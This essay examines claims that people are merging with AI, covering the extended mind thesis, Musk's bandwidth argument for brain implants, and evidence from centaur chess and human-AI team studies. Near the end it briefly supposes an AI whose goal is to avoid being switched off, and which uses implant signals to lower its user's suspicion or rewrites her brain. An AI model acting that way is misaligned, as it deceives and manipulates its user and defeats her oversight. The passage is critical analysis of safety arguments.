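Otto's notebook is always available to him because he carries it everywhere. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their test, except for a user who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since made that reliance and skill ordinary. Search engines and AI assistants such as ChatGPT are within reach for most of the day, so they do well on availability, although both need a connection and a company that keeps the service running. The company can also replace the model behind an assistant overnight, which may change the answers it gives.

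The assistant is the easiest of the three to use. Otto has to find the right page, and someone using a search engine has to choose search terms, pick a link and find the relevant passage. An assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns a single answer.

The three differ most in automatic trust. Otto trusts his notebook with good reason, because he wrote it. A search engine traditionally returns a list of pages that may disagree. In the position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that such lists encouraged people to compare sources. They call an AI assistant an "oracle" when it gives one fluent answer and hides how it chose the evidence. They note that research on automation has found that people tend to accept confident recommendations too readily, particularly under time pressure. So a credulous user may meet the trust condition with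 an assistant, while a careful user will not. Oddly, this means that people who check an AI's answers less have a better claim to have made it part of their minds.

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, apply the conditions to a man called Theodore, who has an AI moral adviser on his phone. It is always there, he consults it regularly, and he accepts its advice without hesitation. If the conditions are enough, Theodore himself reasons about ethics whenever the adviser does. Erler and Müller prefer not to rely on this conclusion because the extended mind thesis is controversial. They see nothing wrong with Theodore leaving his investments to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. But they think someone who can only repeat a machine's reasons for a serious moral choice has failed to develop an important part of himself.

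Only the notebook clearly meets the doubtful condition, that the user consciously accepted the information in the past. A user can't have already accepted an answer that an assistant composes on the spot. Clark and Chalmers could drop this condition so that the assistant qualifies, but it ensured that Otto himself had accepted what his extended memory contained.

None of the conditions concerns whose purposes the resource serves. The question hardly arises for Otto, because a notebook has no purposes of its own. But an AI assistant's maker chooses the goals it is trained towards and decides what it will and won't say. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners.

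Clark and Chalmers unintentionally show how serious that would be. They describe a Twin Otto who wrote down the wrong address for a museum in his notebook, so he believes it is on 51st Street and walks there. If someone else had altered the entry, that person might have changed his belief without persuading him of anything. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in his notebook, but they accept that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person.

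An assistant can also affect what its user wants to say. Someone might begin an email without much idea of how to finish it, then accept the ending an AI proposes. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for hybrid processes like this, and places them between creation that a person directs from within and the kind of extension that Otto's notebook provides. The new category seems justified, since Otto's notebook doesn't generate suggestions.

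### Whether using a tool makes it part of the mind

Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, think that it rests on what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which means treating one thing as part of another because the two interact closely. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which Clark says that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that run to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. In the same way, someone could carry a notebook everywhere and trust it completely without its becoming part of their memory.

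Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve states with meaning of their own. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers follow a convention, but a person can have a thought without anyone agreeing on what it means. They also argue that brains and gadgets process information on different principles. They say that, as far as the evidence shows, cognitive processes take place only in brains, though they accept that new evidence could change this.

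Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. They list personal computers and mobile phones among the devices that can't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, and phones now do both. A language model may still work very differently from a brain, and Adams and Aizawa could still deny that its words have any meaning of their own. But even if an AI assistant did think, that would add little support to the cyborg claim, because people can rely heavily on a colleague, who also thinks, without her becoming part of their minds. Clark and Chalmers would allow some exceptions, such as a very close couple in which one partner remembers things for both, though even these partners can disagree about matters such as where to live.

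Clark answered Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, arguing that the two sides have mostly misunderstood each other. In the original argument, Clark and Chalmers compare what the notebook does for Otto with what memory does for Inga, and they challenge critics to find a difference that matters. They do not argue that the notebook must be part of Otto's mind because he uses it a lot. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis against both of Adams and Aizawa's main criticisms.

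In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the argument commits the fallacy, but they add the requirement that the whole system must take responsibility for the meaningful things it does. Otto and his notebook arguably meet this requirement, since he would cross out the old address if the museum moved. A person with an AI assistant has more trouble meeting it. She can apologise for a false claim she copied from the assistant, but she can't see why it made the claim or correct whatever caused it.

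The reply to Adams and Aizawa keeps the extended mind thesis defensible, but it supports the claim about Otto's notebook more than Musk's claim that phone users are already cyborgs. Even if Clark is entirely right, the thesis covers only the parts of a phone that its owner relies on as Otto relies on his notebook. A list of saved addresses might qualify, but a social media feed that the owner distrusts would not, however many hours she spent looking at it.

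### What people lose when they rely on a machine

If people treat computers as an outside memory, they should make less effort to remember what a computer will keep for them. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In one experiment, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them afterwards than those who thought it would save them. In another, participants recalled the correct folder for 49 per cent of the statements, but only 23 per cent of the statements themselves. The folder question was easier, because there were only a few folders and the experimenters reminded participants of each statement when asking where it was.

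These results have a mixed replication record. In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard questions, suggesting that the questions had made them think of computers. Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment with a larger sample in 2018, as part of a project that re-ran 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no such effect. The finding about saving has held up better. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, provided they think the saving is reliable. This condition fits Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on trust.

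Forgetting an address that a phone has stored does little harm. Losing a skill is more serious, and recent experiments have tested whether using AI has this effect. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers. They improved even more in practice and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

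Shen and Tamkin found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who left the coding to it. The study covered a single short session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

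Studies of AI's effect on mental effort have mixed results. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* describes a randomised study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to plan and monitor their own work. It also cites studies in which AI had small to medium positive effects on higher-order thinking. The effect seems to depend a great deal on how people use the assistant.

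Experienced professionals may be at risk too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found a growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients could explain some or all of the fall.

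Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people have handed mental work to writing and calculators for centuries, often without becoming less capable overall. They think AI is different because it can also take over explaining and evaluating. Clark and Chalmers would expect removing part of a coupled system to reduce performance, just as removing part of the brain would. So we can't tell from the experiments whether the students had lost part of an extended mind or had failed to learn some mathematics. The answer makes little difference to the question of control, because people who direct an AI have to notice when it goes wrong, and they may be losing the skills to do that.

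### When the phone directs the person

Musk's examples are all of people using machines for their own ends, such as answering a question, doing a calculation or calling a friend, while Altman's are of machines directing people. He writes that the algorithms optimize for whatever goals their creators set, in ways no human could have worked out, and that he has "a very hard time resisting" them. He adds that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be, and remembers wistfully when he had an attention span.

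Altman's examples make it more believable that people have begun to merge with AI, but they also raise doubts that the human will be in charge afterwards. Experiments in which AI changes people's opinions add to the worry. An advocate could reply that these are faults of badly designed products and that a better merge would avoid them. That may be true, but the advocate then can't easily argue that an implant is safe because it continues what phones already do, since the implant would also have to reverse who directs whom.

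Gutoreva and colleagues accept the continuity claim almost completely and treat it as a warning. They argue that AI increasingly selects what people see before they start thinking about it, so a person may be nominally in control of a choice the AI has already framed. A person supervising an AI in this position uses habits of thought that the AI helped form. They therefore want developers and regulators to design the human and the AI as one system in which each keeps the other in check, rather than treat AI as a separate thing to restrain from outside. People would set the goals and make the value judgements. The AI would show its sources and uncertainty, and prompt users to check its answers when the stakes are high. They suggest that one measure of how tightly the two are coupled is how often a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions.

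The design advice is good, but the case for giving up on outside restraint is much weaker. Gutoreva and colleagues admit that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims about chatbots may not apply to AI agents that act on their own for long periods. An agent that works while its user sleeps is not part of her thinking in any useful sense, and she would need limits on what it can do regardless of her views on the extended mind.

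Altman's own experience suggests another reason for keeping some distance from the technology. He writes that he was becoming extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it. He could fight it because he recognised that the pull came from outside him, and because he could put the phone down. With an implant that felt like part of his own mind, he might not have noticed anything to resist.

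## How a faster link is supposed to make AI part of a person

Musk wants people to experience AI as part of themselves, and he expects the speed of the connection to decide whether they do. In his 2017 interview on Wait But Why, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. People send information to machines very slowly.
2. If the link is slow, the person and the AI are only weakly integrated.
3. A weakly integrated AI will go off by itself, because people are too slow to talk to.
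4. The more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them, since its goals may conflict with theirs.
5. A much faster link would therefore make people safer.

The AI would run in the cloud, customised for its user, and the implant would connect her to it. Musk insists that the AI would be part of her. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban.

This reasoning, the bandwidth premise, conflates the claims that a faster link might make AI more useful to a person, that it might make the AI feel like part of her, and that it might make the AI safe. Musk's defence against AI depends on the claim about safety, but most of the evidence for faster links is about usefulness.

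### What Musk's figures measure

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a friend picks one of eight doors at random. You can find out which one by asking three yes-or-no questions that each rule out half the remaining doors, so her choice carries three bits. If she picks a new door every second and tells you which, she is communicating at three bits per second. If you already know she always picks the red door, her announcements give you no information, however fast she makes them. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, suggested to The Transmitter that one way to think about the rate is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

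In Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that computers can communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while people typing on a phone manage about 10, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wants Humans To Embrace Cybernetic Borg Implants* gives the same figures, and Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that the problem is the speed of the connection, "particularly output". The organisers' summary, World Government Summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk*, has no bandwidth figures, so the figures come from press reports. In an undated interview with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, Musk gave a higher figure for people, a peak of "a few hundred bits per second", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on AI infrastructure*. But he was explaining why AI and robots will need more network capacity, and the quoted passage doesn't mention merging.

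His figure of 10 is a good estimate for typing, though for a faster typist than the one he had in mind. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) starts from an expert who types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter from the preceding text, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

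Musk's Dubai figures make a computer 100 billion times faster at communicating than a person with a phone, but they measure two different things. The trillion is the number of bits per second a machine can transmit, whether or not they tell anyone anything new, while the 10 includes only what the typist chooses to write. By the typist's measure, a chatbot that writes 100 words a second produces about 500 bits per second. That is 50 times her rate, and a company can run a million copies of the chatbot at once. So people are much slower than AI, but Musk's ratio isn't much use for estimating how much a faster link would help them.

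### Whether people have more to say than they can type

Musk's argument assumes that fingers hold people back. If so, people should be much faster at tasks that don't depend on their fingers. These are some of the rates that Zheng and Meister collected:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
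| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for speaking comes from a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. It is three times the figure for listening to English, largely because they accounted only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the lower figure also accounts for everything a listener can guess from the rest of the conversation. They found that speakers of languages with less information in each syllable tend to say more syllables per second, so different languages convey information at similar rates. We would expect this if speech were limited by thinking or understanding rather than by how fast people can move their mouths.

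Blindfolded speedcubing separates perception from movement more clearly. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a recent record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between inspecting and solving, whereas inspection should take far less time than solving if hands were the bottleneck.

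Zheng and Meister conclude that people's belief in a much faster inner life is an illusion, which they name after Musk. In the next second a person could do or think any of about a thousand things, and they suggest that this makes her feel that she could do them all at once. In practice she does them one after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

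The implants in their survey are slower than a good typist. One decodes a paralysed person's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Another decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second if each word again counts as five bits. Newer implants may well be faster. Devices that don't require surgery can be much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a headband to point at targets achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

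These rates are evidence about today's devices, while Musk's claim is about what a much better device could read. An architect might picture a house in a moment and then spend an afternoon drawing it. An implant that could copy the picture straight from her brain would save her the afternoon. Advocates of merging can therefore reply that intentions are richer than speech, and that timing people as they talk, type or turn cubes can't measure the difference. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dreaming because it would be hard even to define a rate for them.

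The reply can't be dismissed yet. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is sceptical of Musk's vision but accepts that all existing measurements come from people acting through their natural bodies. Whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings, and how fast it is, "remains an empirical question". Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He was still convinced by the low figure for conscious tasks. Describing a house is a conscious task, so the signals that keep the architect upright wouldn't help her do it.

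Her mental picture may also be less detailed than it seems. Zheng and Meister suggest asking guests at a dinner party to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them. The guests would have felt that they were seeing it all sharply, but they could describe surprisingly little of it. The architect may likewise be working out many of the details as she draws. If so, she spends much of her afternoon designing the house, and an implant couldn't save her that time.

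Even if the recorded signals contain enough detail, a computer has to find the part she means to communicate. Jiang distinguishes the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can recognise in them, and what the person would confirm as her own expression. More electrodes directly increase the number of signals recorded. They may also improve recognition, but the gains shrink as the obvious errors disappear. When she is about to say one word, though, her brain activity may also reflect words she has considered and rejected, and others she is silently reading. Someone has to choose among them, and if the computer always chooses for her, it is no longer clear that she is the one speaking. Prediction can still save her time, as it does when a phone suggests the right word, but she needs time to check the suggestions.

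Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet many of their electrical rhythms run at similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may help set this pace, since they work in much the same way across mammals and commands have to reach them in time. Jiang infers that a stream of intentions running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need a brain with different timing. This argument is suggestive but weaker than the one about confirmation. Similar rhythms don't show how much information each cycle carries, and the architect's picture could be rich without changing quickly.

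An experiment could test the reply. A computer would pick a design at random from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones, and a volunteer with an implant would study it for as long as she liked. The experimenters would then remove the design, and she would try to send it by thinking of it. If a second computer could identify the design after one second, including the time she needed to confirm it, she would have sent 100 bits in that second, well above the rate of speech. The choice would have to be random because otherwise the second computer could guess much of the answer. She would also have to work from memory, because her visual system processes whatever is in front of her, whether or not she wants to communicate it. The advocates' case would be stronger still if the rate kept climbing as engineers added electrodes. If it levelled off near the rate of speech however many they added, Zheng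 and Meister would probably be right.

### How much time a faster link would save

Suppose the experiment succeeds and implants make communication many times faster. The benefit for any particular task depends on how much of the task is communication. Computer engineers have a formula for this called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a computation is of limited use if the rest stays slow:

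S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the task's time spent communicating, s is how many times faster communication becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole task becomes. The faster link cuts the communication time from p to p/s and leaves the rest of the task's time, 1 − p, unchanged.

Suppose a planner and an AI take ten hours to write a bus timetable, and the planner spends one of those hours telling the AI what she wants, so p = 0.1. A link ten times faster cuts that hour to six minutes, so the job takes 9.1 hours and S is 1.10. An infinitely fast link removes the hour altogether, and S = 1/0.9, or 1.11. S can't go any higher by improving the link, because the other nine hours are spent on the planner's thinking and checking and the AI's computing.

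An advocate could answer that AI keeps getting faster, so communication will take up a growing share of the time. That's true up to a point. Suppose the nine hours consist of four hours of computing and five of the planner thinking and checking. If the computing becomes instant, the job takes six hours and p rises to one-sixth. An infinitely fast link would then make the job only 1.2 times as fast, because the planner would still need her five hours. She could let the AI do her thinking too, but that would raise the question of whether she was still contributing anything.

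The share p is large when someone already knows what she wants to say and only has to convey it, as when she dictates a letter or copies a text. It may be close to 1 for a paralysed person who has to spell out an email one letter at a time. With p = 0.9, a link ten times faster would let him finish 5.3 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one ten times as fast. Such a gain is a very good reason to build implants for people who have lost the ability to speak or move.

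p is tiny for someone deciding whether to take a job, because most of the work is making the decision. It is also small when an AI can do hours of work from a short request. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed user who tells a robot "Siri: sip beer" and leaves it to work out the movements. A cleverer robot needs fewer instructions, so progress in AI can reduce the need for a fast link as well as increase it.

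OpenAI's practical case for investing in Merge Labs is that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. The history of computing supports this, since most people find a mouse easier than typed commands. OpenAI also expects AI to help interpret people's intent from "limited and noisy signals". That could make an implant far more pleasant to use, but it complicates any claim about bandwidth, because the AI's output can contain much more information than the user sent. For example, a user might think of two words and the AI might write a page.

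### Whether a faster link would make AI feel like oneself

Musk thinks someone whose AI had solved a problem would say "I got it", just as people say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry". He also thinks an argument with the AI would feel like an argument with oneself. Urban writes on Wait But Why that this idea didn't feel right to him at first. It suddenly made sense one night, but then it stopped making sense again, and he confused a friend by trying to explain it. He kept going back to imagining an outside system whose voice he could hear in his head.

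His difficulty is understandable, because a large flow of information isn't enough to make its source feel like part of a person. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells that give one eye its colour vision can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Someone watching a film uses this capacity without thinking that the film is part of her. A friend's name contains very little information, yet it feels like her own memory when she recalls it.

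Musk might say that he is mainly interested in output, or that timing is what matters. The second answer is more promising, but timing is different from bandwidth. A lorry full of hard drives carries a huge amount of data per hour, but the delay would be too long for a conversation. If an answer arrived in someone's mind as quickly and effortlessly as a memory, it might well feel like one, even if it contained only a few bits.

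Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam unintentionally illustrate this when they imagine ways of looking up a fact through an implant. In the simplest, the user asks for the fact and reads the answer in her mind's eye. In the next, she asks and a second later just knows the answer without reading it. Both could deliver the same fact in the same number of bits, but they differ in how the answer joins the rest of her thoughts. Naam thinks it will be a very long time before anyone can download a deep understanding of *Moby Dick*, if it ever happens.

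Bandwidth may still contribute to the feeling that AI is part of oneself, since some experiences need a lot of information, but evidence on whether patients feel that a decoded movement is their own would be more relevant than transfer rates. Even if a faster link fully produced that feeling, the safety claim would remain unproven. Urban warns that a hacker might use an implant to change someone's vote without the victim knowing. A successful attack would make the new preference feel like the victim's own.

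### Whether a faster link would make AI safe

Musk reasonably fears that separate AIs, far more intelligent than people, will pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A faster link would improve communication between a person and an AI, but even perfect communication wouldn't necessarily give them the same goals. To remove the danger, the link would have to change the AI's goals or enable the person to stop the AI.

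Musk models the relationship between a person and AI on the one between the cortex and the limbic system. Urban illustrates that relationship with someone eating his ninth sweet in a row while his prefrontal cortex, the part of the cortex most involved in planning, watches in horror. These parts of the brain still conflict, even though the link between them is very fast.

The connection between the two halves of the brain is better evidence for Musk's view. A thick bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, links them, and healthy people experience themselves as one person. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga showed such patients a picture on the left side of their vision, which only the right hemisphere received. A patient would say he had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, but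 would then pick out the matching object with his left hand. For a time, some patients' hands also worked against each other, with one undoing a button that the other had just fastened. Losing a fast link can therefore divide a mind to some extent, so the link must have helped hold it together.

But the hemispheres shared much more than the link. They grew together from one embryo, learned from the same experiences and depend on the same heart. Most patients live ordinary lives as one person after the operation, presumably helped by their single body and the connections that remain deeper in the brain. The evidence suggests that a fast link helps parts with a common interest work together, but it doesn't show that a link would give a person and an AI with different goals a common interest. The AI in Musk's plan would run in a data centre and could keep running after its user died.

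Computers provide a simpler test, because engineers can connect two of them at whatever speed they like, and the results suggest that more bandwidth doesn't turn separate systems into one system with one set of goals. Rival trading firms put their machines in the same building as a stock exchange, with extremely fast links to it, but the machines still trade at one another's expense because their owners want different things and have programmed them accordingly. When a criminal breaks into a hospital's network, a faster connection lets him copy the patients' records sooner.

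A faster link could still help a person monitor the AI, but she may not need many bits to give it orders. Telling it to stop takes one bit, and choosing one of a thousand plans takes about ten, or about a second at the rate Zheng and Meister estimate. She needs far longer to understand the plans and decide which to stop. Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, that people would still think much more slowly than computers. Musk replied that increasing bandwidth "by orders of magnitude" would help without solving everything. But if bandwidth increased a thousandfold, from 10 bits per second to 10,000, the computer would still be 100 million times faster on Musk's Dubai figures. If an AI would act without people today because they communicate too slowly, it is hard to see why it would wait for them at the higher speed.

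The strongest argument for Musk's last step is that an AI could learn more about what people want. Someone who types "looks good" about a plan may be hesitant or uneasy, and a good implant might detect that. Jiang lists emotion, fatigue and the brain's error signals among what better recordings could reveal. Russell's deferential machine, which tries to satisfy preferences it is unsure of, could use this information to avoid mistakes that its user hadn't managed to put into words. Even a modest increase in bandwidth might help with this.

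However, Russell's machine would use the information well because its developers had already given it the right aim. An AI with a goal of keeping its user from switching it off could use the same signals to find out which arguments made her less suspicious. If the implant could also write to her brain, the AI might be able to make her less suspicious without using arguments.

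## Whether the human half of a human-AI pair still adds anything

Suppose two companies buy the same AI. One lets it run alone, and the other connects it to an employee through a brain implant that causes no delay. If the two companies then do equally good work, the second has paid for surgery and a salary with no commercial benefit. If the employee sometimes overrules the AI when it is right, the second company does worse.

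A fast link to an AI gives a person competitive value only if the two together outperform the AI alone (the contribution premise). Advocates of merging usually compare a person using a machine with a person working unaided. Musk's example of how much one person can calculate with a laptop shows that the laptop helps the person, but not that the person improves on what the laptop could do alone.

### Chess after the computers won

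Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that had already overtaken them. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls asking what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, with each man free to consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines did much of the calculating for both players.

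In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament in which people and computers could team up however they liked. The prize money attracted groups of grandmasters with several computers each, according to Kasparov's account, quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Kasparov credits their skill at "coaching" the machines in another passage of the account, quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone.

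One tournament is weak evidence, and the next went differently. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the winning team ran Hydra, a chess program on special multiprocessor hardware, and held off a German human-computer team in the last round. The programmer of Rybka, another powerful engine, came second.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead of the prizes. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Regan judged the moves with Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013. The teams chose Stockfish's top-rated move more often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. A team that plays whatever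 move several engines agree on will tend to match another engine as well, so the error figures may be the better guide. But if Stockfish misjudged a good human idea, neither measure would credit the team for it.

In April 2017 Garry Kasparov told the economist Tyler Cowen that he had "no doubt" a person with several programs would beat the best single program (*Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Conversations with Tyler, 2017). He thought the person should be a good operator but needn't be a very strong player. That December DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had reached a superhuman level within 24 hours by playing against itself and had beaten a champion program. *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a chess team. That may have been right, but the match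 didn't test what a person could add, because AlphaZero played another program rather than a human-computer team.

Better evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he played a rook move that was not in a specialist book. The engines of the time ranked the book's line higher because it won a pawn, even though it led to a drawn ending. He writes that such chances largely disappeared once engines began to use neural networks. One of his wins in the championship came from a clerical error. In another game he had to abandon a plan because it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the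 rules.

According to a press report reposted on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in that championship were draws. The next one ended in August 2025 with 126 draws. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games counted as wins only because one of the players had died. Ten people shared the title.

These results show that experts can no longer add enough to their engines to beat one another. They don't prove that a person adds nothing, because every player had an engine. A small human contribution could also fail to show up in chess results, since a slightly better player can't force a win against very accurate defence. In a forum discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player says that people still help by finding mistakes in opening books and by comparing engines whose weaknesses they know.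 But programs have begun to take over the comparing too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Entering an unaided engine in the correspondence championship would settle much of the dispute.

The players all worked at screens, so the games can't directly test an implant. But they count against the idea that a slow link makes the human useless, because correspondence players had days to exchange information with their machines before each move and still stopped winning.

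### When people overrule a better machine

Chess might be unusual, because it has fixed rules and an exact test of success. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of work. It takes 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

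Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

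Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Each hotel review had only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Suppose the participants overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 reviews and were right about 8. The AI would have been right about the other 12, so the pair would score four percentage points lower than the AI alone, which is the loss the experimenters found.

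Overruling gets harder to do well as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, a person who overrules it twice and catches its one mistake only breaks even, because she also replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If she overrules it three times, the pair does worse than the AI alone. The obsolescence premise assumes an AI far ahead of people at nearly everything, so advocates of merging need the human to be useful in the same cases where these experiments found that she made the results worse.

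There are good reasons to doubt that g = −0.54 holds generally. The AI systems in the studies are now old. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job according to what each did best, and these showed a small average gain but had too little data to rule out a loss. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, also showed a gain (g = 0.19), which might have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone.

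Most participants had little opportunity to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Those conditions averaged g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 for conditions without it, although neither figure clearly differed from zero. Explanations from the AI seemed to help when people also got feedback (g = 0.3) and to hurt when they didn't (g = −0.31). No study had deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

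Someone with an implant might use the same AI for years and learn its weaknesses, an advantage that nobody in the experiments had. But this learning may not support the merger argument. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants given informative signals learned over time to side with a better-performing AI. If the AI is better in almost every case, a perfect learner will almost always defer to it, and the pair will perform almost exactly as well as the AI alone.

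A more promising possibility is to combine the two opinions using a formula that sets the weight of each. Berger and colleagues note that people and AI reliably do better together when researchers combine their independent judgements statistically. Even a person who judges less well than the AI can help if she makes different mistakes. An implant that detected how confident she felt might supply such a judgement faster and more precisely than a mouse click. But she would then only be supplying data to the formula, which would determine when her judgement counted and give it less weight as the AI improved.

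### Doctors, patients and chatbots

Medicine offers a harder test, since doctors have long training and strong reasons to be careful. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, had a median score of 92 per cent.

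The doctors had access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did, but using it barely improved their diagnoses. This may be partly because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the AI, while the doctors received no training in writing one. The trial provides little evidence about whether AI could have done the whole job, because the cases were summaries written after someone had already talked to the patient, examined her and decided which facts to include.

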